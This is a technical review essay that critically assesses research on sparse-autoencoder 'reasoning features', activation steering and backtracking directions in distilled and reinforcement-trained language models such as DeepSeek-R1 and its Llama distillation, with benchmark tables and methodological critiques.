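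The full test added AIME 2024 (30 harder competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The model answered each question four times, and the majority answer counted. Without steering, it scored 53.3% on AIME (averaging about 12,400 tokens of reasoning), 93.2% on MATH-500 (about 3,900 tokens) and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond (about 7,900 tokens). The paper's results table covers seven of the ten features. Here, each entry is the change in score from that baseline, in percentage points, with the change in reasoning length in brackets.

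| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−10%) | −0.2 (−13%) | −3.5 (−15%) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+19%) | +2.2 (+5%) | +2.0 (+8%) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+13%) | +1.8 (+5%) | +4.0 (+5%) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+14%) | +0.8 (+21%) | +1.0 (+14%) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (+3%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +3.0 (+3%) |
| 46691 | +3.4 (+13%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +4.0 (+1%) |
| 61104 | +13.4 (−3%) | +1.8 (−8%) | +3.0 (−5%) |

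On MATH-500, amplifying feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points and lengthened the reasoning by about 5%, while amplifying feature 16778 raised accuracy by 0.8 points and lengthened the reasoning by 20.5%. The abstract's figures, a 2.2% improvement in performance and 20.5% longer reasoning, therefore come from different features.

Steering feature 61104 produced the largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, and shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so longer output alone doesn't explain that gain. Extra text also doesn't reliably help, since amplifying one of the "wait" features that Troitskii and colleagues studied made solutions much longer and less accurate. But for the five features that raised both accuracy and length, the experiment cannot show whether the added length caused the higher accuracy. Testing this would require making the unsteered model write equally long solutions,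 for instance by inserting words that prompt it to continue. Ma and colleagues point out that such simple insertions can substantially raise scores on these benchmarks.

The main results also compare steering only with an unsteered baseline, not with steering random features. This is a serious gap because Cho and colleagues found that random features can produce much of a steering gain. If 46 random features also produced nine small gains, 29 results near or slightly below the baseline and eight larger losses, we would learn nothing from the reasoning labels about which features help.

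Chance could account for much of the rest. The 13.4 points on AIME amount to four problems out of 30. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in first-try accuracy, with some of the largest variation on AIME 2024. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.7% on AIME 2024 with one seed and 61.7% with another. A majority vote over four answers reduces this noise but may not reduce it enough. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) tested the distilled Llama model on AIME 2025 with four answers per problem. Across three seeds, average accuracy stayed between 33.3% and 35.0%, while the share of problems solved at least once ranged from 46.7% to 56.7%.

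Six of the seven features beat the baseline on every benchmark, but they all share one baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, every feature will look good. Even feature 3942, which the team had not selected for accuracy, solved one more AIME problem than the baseline. The MATH-500 gains are also less reliable because the team used the same 500 problems to choose the features. AIME and GPQA are less affected by this selection, but they are much smaller.

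The effect on length is more convincing. Five features lengthened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, and each MATH-500 average covers 500 problems. In the paper's example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates in about 1,500 tokens without steering and 2,000 with it. The steered model reviews its method, writes "I think I've covered all the bases here", and gives the same correct answer. Without a comparison to random features, it is unclear whether the extra checking is specific to these features or a common response to steering.

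### Looking for the same features in the base model

Galichin and colleagues also claim that the features are absent from base models and emerge only with reasoning fine-tuning. They tested this with stage-wise model diffing, a technique from Anthropic that starts with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continues training it after changing the model, the text or both. This makes the SAE's features easier to track across stages than training a new SAE from scratch each time.

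They first trained an SAE on activations from Llama-3.1-8B on SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text. They then introduced the distilled model and R1's solutions one at a time, in both orders. At each stage, they counted a feature from the original experiment as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any direction in the current dictionary.

| Model | Text | Top 200 features present | 46 verified features present |
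|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 6% | 0% |
| Distilled | Ordinary | 9% | 0% |
| Base | R1's solutions | 17% | 4% |
| Distilled | R1's solutions (text changed first) | 78% | 60% |
| Distilled | R1's solutions (model changed first) | 73% | 51% |

In the second row, none of the verified features appeared when the distilled model processed ordinary text, although its weights were the same as in the last two rows. The SAE was trained on too little reasoning text to learn those directions. A feature missing from a dictionary may therefore still be available in the model, so the other rows should be read cautiously.

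The third row is better evidence for the claim, because there the base model did process R1's solutions and only 4% of the verified features appeared. But the comparison still favours the distilled model. The features came from an SAE trained on that model, and fine-tuning may have rotated a feature's direction without changing its function. The paper acknowledges that its threshold would miss such cases. The SAEs in the last two rows also had two rounds of further training, while the one in the third row had one. A fairer comparison would give the base model's SAE a second round on R1's solutions. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 4% and 60%, but the gap doesn't show that the base model lacks equivalent features.

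Even a perfect version of this comparison would show only what imitating R1 added, because the distilled model had no reinforcement learning of its own. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Oops, Wait* that words like "wait" and "alternatively" are frequent in the texts used for this kind of training. A model that learns to predict such texts has to learn when "wait" is likely to come next, so a feature that fires around the word is unsurprising. R1, which wrote the texts, was shaped by reinforcement learning, but that does not mean the two models reason with the same features.

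Distilled models are popular subjects partly because they are small and good at reasoning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes DeepSeek's finding that small models improved more by imitating R1 than by undergoing the same reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning alone can produce large gains. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without an imitation stage, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024. To find out whether reinforcement learning creates or strengthens the features Galichin and colleagues found, someone would have to apply it to Llama-3.1-8B and repeat the comparison.

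### Steering the full R1

In 2025, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. One SAE was trained on a custom set of reasoning problems and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large mathematics dataset. According to the files in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics SAE has 28,672 features and keeps the 128 strongest on each token. The "l37" in the name suggests that it reads activations from layer 37.

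Goodfire's features included some for backtracking, but the published steering examples concern other behaviour. R1 was asked to multiply 1024 by 2 and switched to division when Goodfire raised a division feature to a strength of 5, 6 or 7. Raising a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" to the same strengths shortened R1's deliberation about the meaning of life.

Steering R1 failed when it began with the first token of the reasoning, and worked only when it began after an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. Unusually strong activations, which normally occur at the start of a response, appeared towards the end of the opening instead. A null result from steering such a model may therefore only mean that steering began too early.

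In most models, steering a feature more strongly makes the output fixate on its concept until the text becomes incoherent. With some of R1's features, very strong steering first returned the model to its original behaviour, and the text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire tentatively suggests that R1 detects the disturbance and corrects for it, perhaps because reasoning training rewards a model for noticing when it is confused.

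A simpler possibility is that later layers respond differently to very strong steering, as Hewitt's vector with four effects at four strengths would suggest. Ordinary chat models can also recover from steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that in 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering continued. Setting 26 associated features to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, and controls with random features supported the link. These explicit restarts may have a different cause from R1's return to its original behaviour, but they weaken the case for attributing such recovery to reasoning training.

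Goodfire says it had not studied either effect systematically, and its post gives no success rates or benchmark scores. The full R1 was also not trained by reinforcement learning alone, since *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes final training stages that included SFT. Separating the effects of reinforcement learning and SFT would require comparing R1 with earlier versions of the same model, but Goodfire released no matching SAE for DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek built R1. Goodfire's SAEs show that R1 has features for backtracking, but not whether reinforcement learning produced them.

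## A test of whether "reasoning features" track reasoning or only its wording

Galichin and colleagues chose features that fire near words like "wait" and "maybe". Such a feature could track the reasoning that goes with the words, or it could respond to the words alone. Ma and colleagues designed tests to distinguish the two and applied them in 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, dataset or method of ranking features. One configuration used the distilled Llama model and SAE from the previous section. None of the features they examined in detail passed. They posted the paper in January 2026 and published a revised version that year at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

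### What a reasoning feature would have to do

The paper sets three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it fires reliably on reasoning in many domains, and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays quiet on ordinary text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** it keeps firing when someone rewrites a piece of reasoning in another style without changing the logic.

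Reasoning here includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning. All three criteria concern what makes a feature fire, and none requires the feature to influence the model's answer.

### Why sparsity could favour wording

Reasoning texts share certain words, but the reasoning itself differs from problem to problem. Ma and colleagues argue that an SAE will represent the shared words more readily. It can represent a recurring word with a single feature, but representing the reasoning would need many features active at once, which SAE training discourages.

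Their theorem makes this precise for a simplified activation with a fixed part and a varying part:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The random vector g has a Gaussian coordinate with variance 1/N in each of N other directions, which are perpendicular to v₁ and to each other. The varying part therefore has an expected squared length of b² for any N.

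Suppose the dictionary W already contains all these directions. The sparse code z then minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature strengths:

$$\lVert h - Wz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, the solution treats each coordinate separately. It moves the coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. A typical coordinate of the varying part has size b/√N, which shrinks as N grows, until nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem bounds the expected squared length that survives:

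$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{\mathrm{varying}}\rVert^2 \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{N}}{2b}$$

Since u² is proportional to N, the bound falls exponentially with the number of directions.

Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that the cue and the varying part start out equally strong and the cutoff is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length, whatever N is. The varying part does much worse:

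| Directions N | Typical coordinate | Squared length kept | Theorem's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 15% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0006% | 0.007% |

The loss is slower in an SAE that keeps only the K strongest features. A second theorem bounds the surviving share by (K/N)(2 ln 2N + 2), or about 11% when K = 50 and N = 10,000.

The theorem rests on a weak assumption, that the varying part has no structure. If backtracking, splitting into cases and substituting into an equation each had their own direction, and only one or two occurred at a time, their strength would be concentrated in a few coordinates. The penalty would then preserve them just as it preserves the cue. SAEs were designed to find this kind of structure. The theorem explains how an SAE could miss diffuse reasoning, but whether reasoning is diffuse has to be tested empirically. Ma and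 colleagues call the analysis stylized and say that it does not fully describe how SAEs train.

### Choosing the candidates

The team used two collections of worked reasoning. One, s1K-1.1, has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini. The other has about 6,000 general questions with step-by-step answers. For ordinary text they used the Pile, a large mixed corpus. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

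$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\mathrm{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\mathrm{ordinary}}}{s}$$

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. The 100 features with the largest d became the candidates. This is a more general method than ReasonScore, because it needs no list of words, but anything that distinguishes the two kinds of text can produce a large d. (Comparing rewarded with unrewarded solutions has a similar problem, since a solution cut off before its answer earns no reward.)

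The 64-token limit probably affected which features became candidates. If the team kept the start of each text, as truncation usually does, their sample mostly contained the openings of solutions and seldom showed a model abandoning one approach for another. Many of the candidates do respond to openings such as "First, I need to", and the selection may have missed features for backtracking.

The two reasoning collections also produced mostly different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both collections. This is evidence against the idea that the candidates track reasoning in general.

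### Injecting a few words into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, the team found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly, then inserted a few of them into ordinary passages, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight insertion methods, such as placing the tokens at the start, scattering them or replacing existing words, and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. The largest of the eight effects determined the feature's class. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates fell into each class for the distilled Llama model, and the range across the 14 main configurations.

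| Class | Cohen's d after injection | Distilled Llama, mathematics | Distilled Llama, general questions | Main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 46 | 25 | 23–66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 14 | 6–16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 14–25 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 23 | 41 | 10–55 |

Ma and colleagues report that injected tokens activated 45–90% of the candidates, compared with 59–94% in the January version. The range widens to 43–96% with the configurations in the appendix. These figures include the weakly token-driven features, whose average activation may have moved by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Counting only effects of 0.5 or more lowers the share to 29–75% in the main configurations, which is still a lot for so small a change to the text. In the two Gemma 2 models in the appendix,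 it is only 8–20%.

The paper also compares activation strengths for one layer of Gemma-3-12B. Injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The injected words therefore reproduced the strong activations better than the typical ones.

In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) repeated the injection test on the distilled Llama model and got nearly the same split, with 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes. They also measured how much of the preceding text each feature depends on. They used the gradient to calculate what share of the influence on a feature's activation comes from each earlier position, then measured the spread of these shares by their entropy, as ReasonScore does for words. Here the entropy is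 in bits, so an even spread over 16 positions gives 4. Token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 21 positions, and context-dependent features averaged 4.68 bits, or about 26 positions. By comparison, a feature in Gemma 2 2B that detects the name "Robert" has 0.98 bits, or about two positions. So even the features that Ma and colleagues call token-driven seem to depend on a good deal of context, although a few words are enough to raise their activation.

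Ma and colleagues' experiment lacks a control that inserts random words in the same places, which would show how much of the effect depends on the words themselves. Some features respond to position more than to words, and in one configuration, placing the original tokens at the start of the passage gave the largest effect for 70% of the features. At another layer of the same distilled model, Lin and colleagues examined 25 features selected for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and found that 21 fired almost exclusively on the first token.

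### Writing counterexamples with a language model

The team used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples to the candidates that injection did not explain, taking at most 20 features from each configuration. Gemini proposed a description of what each feature detects, based on the feature's strongest examples, and then wrote two kinds of text. False positives were passages that matched the description but contained no reasoning, and they succeeded if the feature reached at least half of its highest activation on reasoning text. False negatives were paraphrases of the strongest examples, meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording, and they succeeded if the feature stayed below 5% of that highest activation. Gemini wrote five of each per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once three of each had succeeded, and then gave a final verdict.

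The test classified none of the 248 features in the main experiments as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also found none among another 126 features in the appendix. Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B is typical. It fires on the "I" in "First, I need to", equally strongly whether the writer is about to wipe a table or plan a calculation. It did not fire on a paraphrase that divides nine cookies among three friends without using the phrase.

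Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. In one passage that was supposed to contain no reasoning, someone assembling a bookshelf has to determine which board goes at the bottom and looks for pre-drilled holes. That is planning, which the paper's definition counts as reasoning. Another passage was supposed to keep its reasoning when paraphrased but lost it. The original writer plans how to approach the ethics of AI, while the paraphrase simply states that the risks are greatest when developers collect data, so a feature that tracked planning should not activate on it.

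The criteria are also strict. With up to 50 attempts of each kind, Gemini would probably find three errors even in a feature that is wrong on one text in ten. However, the paper reports that three quarters of 153 features needed no more than two rounds, so errors were common. More seriously, the team never ran the procedure on a feature already known to track something abstract, so it is hard to know whether any feature could pass.

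Lin and colleagues instead gave each feature a graded score, equal to how much of its activation survives a paraphrase minus how much survives when the original words are shuffled into nonsense. The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent one. This suggests that features depend on wording to different degrees, which a label of "genuine" or "confound" hides.

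### Steering, and which models had reasoning training

In a small steering study, the team amplified the top three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B one at a time, adding twice each feature's highest activation. The unsteered model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 37.9% on GPQA Diamond.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

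Ma and colleagues describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, but the fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give 25%, so feature 1053 probably disrupted the model's output so badly that it often failed to give a usable answer. Without random features for comparison, the study doesn't show whether the candidate features matter for reasoning.

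The paper presents only one of the six models, the distilled Llama, as a reasoning model. It learned by imitating R1. The paper does not describe how Google trained the Gemma 3 chat models after pretraining. The six also include the distilled model's base, Llama-3.1-8B. Injection activated 83% of the base model's candidates for mathematics and 67% for general questions, compared with 77% and 59% in the distilled model. The layers and SAEs differ, so the small gap means little. But the method found 100 "reasoning features" in the base model, which lacked R1's reasoning training, so their presence is little evidence of that training. The paper does not compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

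### A word detector can still matter

None of the groups whose methods Ma and colleagues criticise seems to have published a direct reply. The version of Galichin and colleagues' paper in the March 2026 AAAI conference proceedings keeps its original claims, but its text was probably final before the criticism came out. The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* accepts both that reasoning-associated features can change a model's reasoning traces and that injection and paraphrase tests can challenge the label "abstract reasoning".

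That seems right to me, because injection shows what turns a feature on but not what it does in later layers. Ma and colleagues take the gains from inserting words like "wait" as a warning that higher scores need not involve a deeper reasoning mechanism. But the inserted word has to affect later computation somehow, and it could do so partly through a feature that detects "wait". Such a feature would fail the injection test, yet removing it could still make the model worse at correcting its mistakes.

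Some evidence suggests that simple words can have this kind of influence. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examines why uninformative tokens prompt base models to reason. In the later pretraining data of the open model Olmo-3-7B, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. When the researchers removed "okay" from that data and retrained the model, the word kept its effect, but retraining on data that paired it with questions redirected the effect. A cue word's effect therefore depends at least partly on what accompanied it in training.

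Interventions on features support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a single SAE feature at only the first generated token started step-by-step reasoning, even when the prompt discouraged it, and raised accuracy on reasoning tasks. The steering helped little once the model was already reasoning. A feature for opening phrases could well produce this pattern. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein instead patched a small set of features from a run with written reasoning into a run without it, which raised the probability the model assigned to the answer.

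Removing features is the better way to test whether a model relies on them. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed three reasoning features one at a time and found that the model became much worse at producing formal mathematical output. The paper concludes that the features are necessary. But the text also became repetitive, with lexical diversity falling by as much as 63%, as would be expected if the suppression had damaged the model's output in general.

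Lin and colleagues' steering results are also a reason for caution about higher scores. They used the same distilled Llama model and SAE as Galichin and colleagues, and measured average accuracy on MATH-500 over four attempts. The unsteered model scored 86.5%. Steering feature 3466, which ReasonScore had selected, raised this by 3.9 points, but steering a random fifth of the dictionary raised it by 3.6. Steering the fifth of the features that depend on the most context produced the largest gain, 4.6 points. The random set is not a matched control for feature 3466, because it involved thousands of features at a lower strength. Even so, a gain of 3.6 points evidently does not require features chosen for reasoning.

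### Groups of features and longer stretches of text

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern single features. Reasoning could be spread over many features, each of which looks like a phrase detector when tested alone. Some features could also respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it. Testing the first possibility would require removing a group of features together and comparing the damage with the damage from removing similar groups.

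*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ran this kind of test on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. On one task, removing nine selected features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that fire about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and sparse autoencoder. The same kind of experiment on Ma and colleagues' candidate features, run on full solutions, would tell us more about those features' role in reasoning than further counterexamples would.

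The failure could also come from reading features one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with two kinds of token-level SAE. They selected one feature for each type of reasoning and set a detection threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents would exceed. When a language model rewrote passages about backtracking without words such as "wait", the span-level feature still detected 66% of them. The token-level features detected under 5%, no better than their false alarm rate on ordinary text.

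This supports Ma and colleagues' criticism of token-level SAEs, but it also suggests that activations contain information about backtracking that does not depend on the usual words. A companion test kept the cue words and removed the reasoning. That comparison is slightly biased towards the span-level SAEs, because the researchers chose the cue words based on what activated the token-level features. They measured only detection, so the result does not show that the model uses this information when it backtracks. Their model was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which suggests that at least some of the information is present before reasoning training.

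## Backtracking and the base-model direction that triggers it

A model backtracks when it breaks off a line of reasoning to revise an earlier step or try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model's distilled version backtrack. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B itself does not cause backtracking. They concluded that training connected a signal already in the base model to a new response.

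Backtracking is hard to measure because it is rare, occurring in fewer than 2% of the sentences in Ward and colleagues' data, and because "wait" is an imperfect marker of it. Hwang and colleagues sorted each "wait" by whether it came before or after the point where the probability of the model's answer jumps. Early ones tend to reconsider or extend the reasoning, while late ones mostly recheck an answer the model has already settled on. More backtracking is not always better. In 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to 60 AIME problems, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found more revision in incorrect solutions, although harder problems probably cause both the errors and the revisions.

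### A direction computed from earlier tokens

Ward and colleagues generated solutions to 300 prompts with the distilled model, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences that backtrack. They then ran the solutions through a model, saved its residual stream, and calculated a difference of means:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{before backtracking sentences}} - \bar h_{\text{before all sentences}}$$

The method gives a single direction and needs no dictionary of features.

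The average activation at the word "Wait" largely reflects the word itself, so steering with it might only make the model repeat the word. At layer 10, the best window for computing the steering vector was about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence, which usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. Vectors from this window produced more backtracking than vectors taken with no offset. The model has not yet written "Wait" at that point, so the vector is more likely to capture something that leads to backtracking.

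However, a feature that appears before backtracking does not necessarily cause it. Backtracking is more common on hard problems, so the vector may also contain whatever distinguishes hard problems from easy ones. *Reflection Steering* (2026) found that a raw direction for reflection also contains general reasoning content, and that steering along it can remove useful information. Its method therefore subtracts the part of the direction that overlaps with the model's average activation during reasoning. Ward and colleagues did not do this, but they did subtract the average over all sentences, which removes some of the shared content.

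One vector comes from the distilled model's activations and the other from the base model's. Both models read the same solutions, so differences in what they would have written cannot affect the comparison.

### One direction, two models

Both vectors made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither produced backtracking in the base model. The vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is very high because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Both worked best around layer 10 of 32 at moderate strengths and had little effect at low strengths.

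Ward and colleagues compared the base-derived vector with five other interventions on the distilled model, all of which had a much smaller effect. These were adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up each activation without changing its direction, and steering with vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. The deduction and set-up vectors are the most useful comparisons because they were derived from the same kind of text, by the same method, as the base-derived vector. Noise still raised the share of "wait" noticeably, apparently without making the text incoherent. This fits Goodfire's suggestion that reasoning models respond to disturbed activations by stopping to correct themselves, so a small part of the vector's effect may be a general reaction to being steered.

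Ward and colleagues multiplied the layer-10 vector by the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, a technique known as the logit lens, and found no significant boost for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost these words but were less effective for steering. The layer-10 vector therefore seems to trigger backtracking through its effect on later layers.

Counting keywords could still exaggerate how much steering increases backtracking. Ward and colleagues compared the keyword method with GPT-4o's labels at several steering strengths. GPT-4o labeled 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking without steering, and 48% at a strength of 12. With that drop, a fivefold increase in flagged sentences, for example, would be a little under a fourfold increase in backtracking, which is still large. GPT-4o may also be too strict, since the team read the flagged sentences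 themselves and judged about 83% to be backtracking.

The direction's ordinary role is less clear. It is present in much of the text the distilled model writes, but the model sometimes backtracks without it and sometimes does not backtrack even when it is strong. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that combine to trigger backtracking. They did not remove it to see whether backtracking became rarer, so the experiment shows that the direction can trigger backtracking but not that the model relies on it.

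### Why the base model might not respond

The simplest reading is that the base model represents something relevant, such as a line of reasoning going badly, and that fine-tuning trained later layers to produce backtracking in response. The similarity between the vectors supports the claim about the base model, but the claim about fine-tuning depends on a null result in the base model, which could have other explanations.

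The base model may respond to steering as strongly as the distilled model but start from a much lower probability of writing "wait". Suppose steering multiplies the odds of "wait" by 20 in both models. If the probability was 2% in the distilled model, it rises to 29%. If it was 0.001% in the base model, it rises to 0.02%, and a reader would see no effect in a few hundred words. The base model might also backtrack in different words. Counting "wait" and "hmm" would miss a sentence that begins "Let's reconsider".

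*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) supports both possibilities. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B spontaneously reflected on its reasoning in only 0.6% of cases, and it tended to use different words from the distilled model. When the team gave it the distilled model's reasoning up to the point where that model had written "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. The distilled model almost always does so, so training made a large difference, but the base model can evidently produce the behaviour in the right context. A fairer version of Ward and colleagues' test would steer both models partway through the same solution and compare the changes in the odds of backtracking.

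Zhu and colleagues also steered models that had no R1-style training. They built their vector from the token just before "wait", and compared it with the same token in places where no reflection followed. They then applied

$$h' = h + \alpha\,v\,\langle h, v\rangle$$

which amplifies whatever component the activation already has along v, where ordinary steering adds a fixed amount. As a comparison, they appended "wait" to the model's text when it finished early, which forces it to continue without touching its activations. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

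| Model | Unsteered | "Wait" appended | Reflection vector amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) |
| R1-distilled 7B | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) |

Appending "wait" made the first two models write far more but barely helped one and hurt the other, so extra length does not explain the gains from the vector. But the results do not include random directions, and they cover accuracy and length but not how often the steered models reflected. A model with 45% accuracy could gain 12 points by working more carefully from the start or by presenting its answers better. On GPQA Diamond, the same method tripled the length of Qwen2.5 7B's answers and lowered its accuracy from 16.2% to 14.8%. These experiments make it less likely that models without reasoning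 training ignore such directions altogether, but they do not show that the directions make those models backtrack.

Ward and colleagues' claim about a shared representation therefore seems fairly secure for this pair of models, but their claim that only the distilled model can use it to backtrack is weaker.

### What the signal might represent

Ward and colleagues tested whether their direction represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) later found a similar signal by starting from success and failure instead of backtracking. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and receives +1 or −1. Using text from after the player discovers the criterion, they subtracted the average activation before the word or mark that satisfies it from the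 average after it. Activation along the resulting direction in Qwen3-8B should be high when the model is likely to succeed.

On AIME problems, activations along this axis were lower in solutions that backtracked, and dropped just before the backtracking began. Qwen3-8B backtracked more often when steered towards low value and less often when steered towards high value. The axis came from text about rewriting paragraphs, so the effect cannot come from copying the wording of mathematical solutions.

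It is less certain that the axis measures expected success. It distinguished correct code from corrupted code, but one of the clearest separations came from replacing variable names with single letters, which leaves a program correct, so the axis may partly track how normal the text looks. Jiang and colleagues also did not examine whether pretraining or later training produces the axis, and nobody has shown that it matches Ward and colleagues' direction.

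A related experiment did use reinforcement learning. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models on mazes and extracted vectors for reward and punishment. Steering with the punishment vector caused excessive backtracking, refusals and expressions of uncertainty on other tasks. Steering also had these effects on the models before the maze training, and the effects largely remained when SFT replaced reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that training uses an existing signal. Unlike in Ward and colleagues' result, the signal also affected the earlier model.

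### Features that raise or lower the probability of "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues worked with the same two Llama models but looked for individual features. They used a crosscoder that covers both models' residual streams after layer 15, and scored each feature's effect on the probability of "wait" by attribution patching. They averaged the scores over 620 solutions, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

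A crosscoder gives each feature one direction for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model. A feature counts as shared if the two directions have similar lengths, and as specific to one model if the other model's direction has a length close to zero. The group of 50 features that promoted "wait" and the group of 50 that suppressed it both contained many shared features, as did the crosscoder as a whole. None of the promoting features were specific to the base model, but some of the suppressing features were. The suppressing group also had more features specific to the distilled model than the promoting group did.

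The classification is unreliable, as Troitskii and colleagues warn, so it doesn't establish that reasoning training created those features. The crosscoder's training penalizes the length of each feature's direction in both models, so it can shrink one model's direction to almost nothing even if that model still uses the feature weakly. The result also covers only features that affect one word.

Most of the promoting features fired on "wait" and "But" in passages where the model backtracked or checked its work. The suppressing features were more varied. Some fired when the model was finishing, for example on the last full stop of the reasoning or on a final answer. Others fired when it started again from an earlier step or expressed uncertainty. A feature that lowers the probability of "wait" can therefore still fire when the model changes course, because the model may return to an earlier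 idea without using the word.

The team steered each of the 100 features at ten strengths while the distilled model looked for three primes that add up to 100. The published examples show four effects:

- The model wrapped up its reasoning, or tried again when the push was reversed.
- It returned to its initial approach.
- It kept writing that it did not know.
- It brought up irrelevant facts.

The last two look more like damage than reasoning. In one example the model invents "Goldlerian Numbers", and in another it repeats "I don't know" until the sentence no longer makes sense. Every added vector was at least half as long as the original activation, and all the examples come from one problem.

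A check on the whole set of features gave mixed results. Amplifying the suppressing features delayed the next "wait", as the attribution scores predicted. Amplifying the promoting features was expected to bring it forward but instead delayed it slightly, which Troitskii and colleagues attribute to steering too strongly. On MATH-500 they steered only the first 100 tokens, because steering the full solution made the text worse. A language model scored the four tested features 83, 58, 36 and 31 out of 100 for how well they produced their intended behaviour. The team thinks these scores are too low, but the labels still seem to describe some features much better than others.

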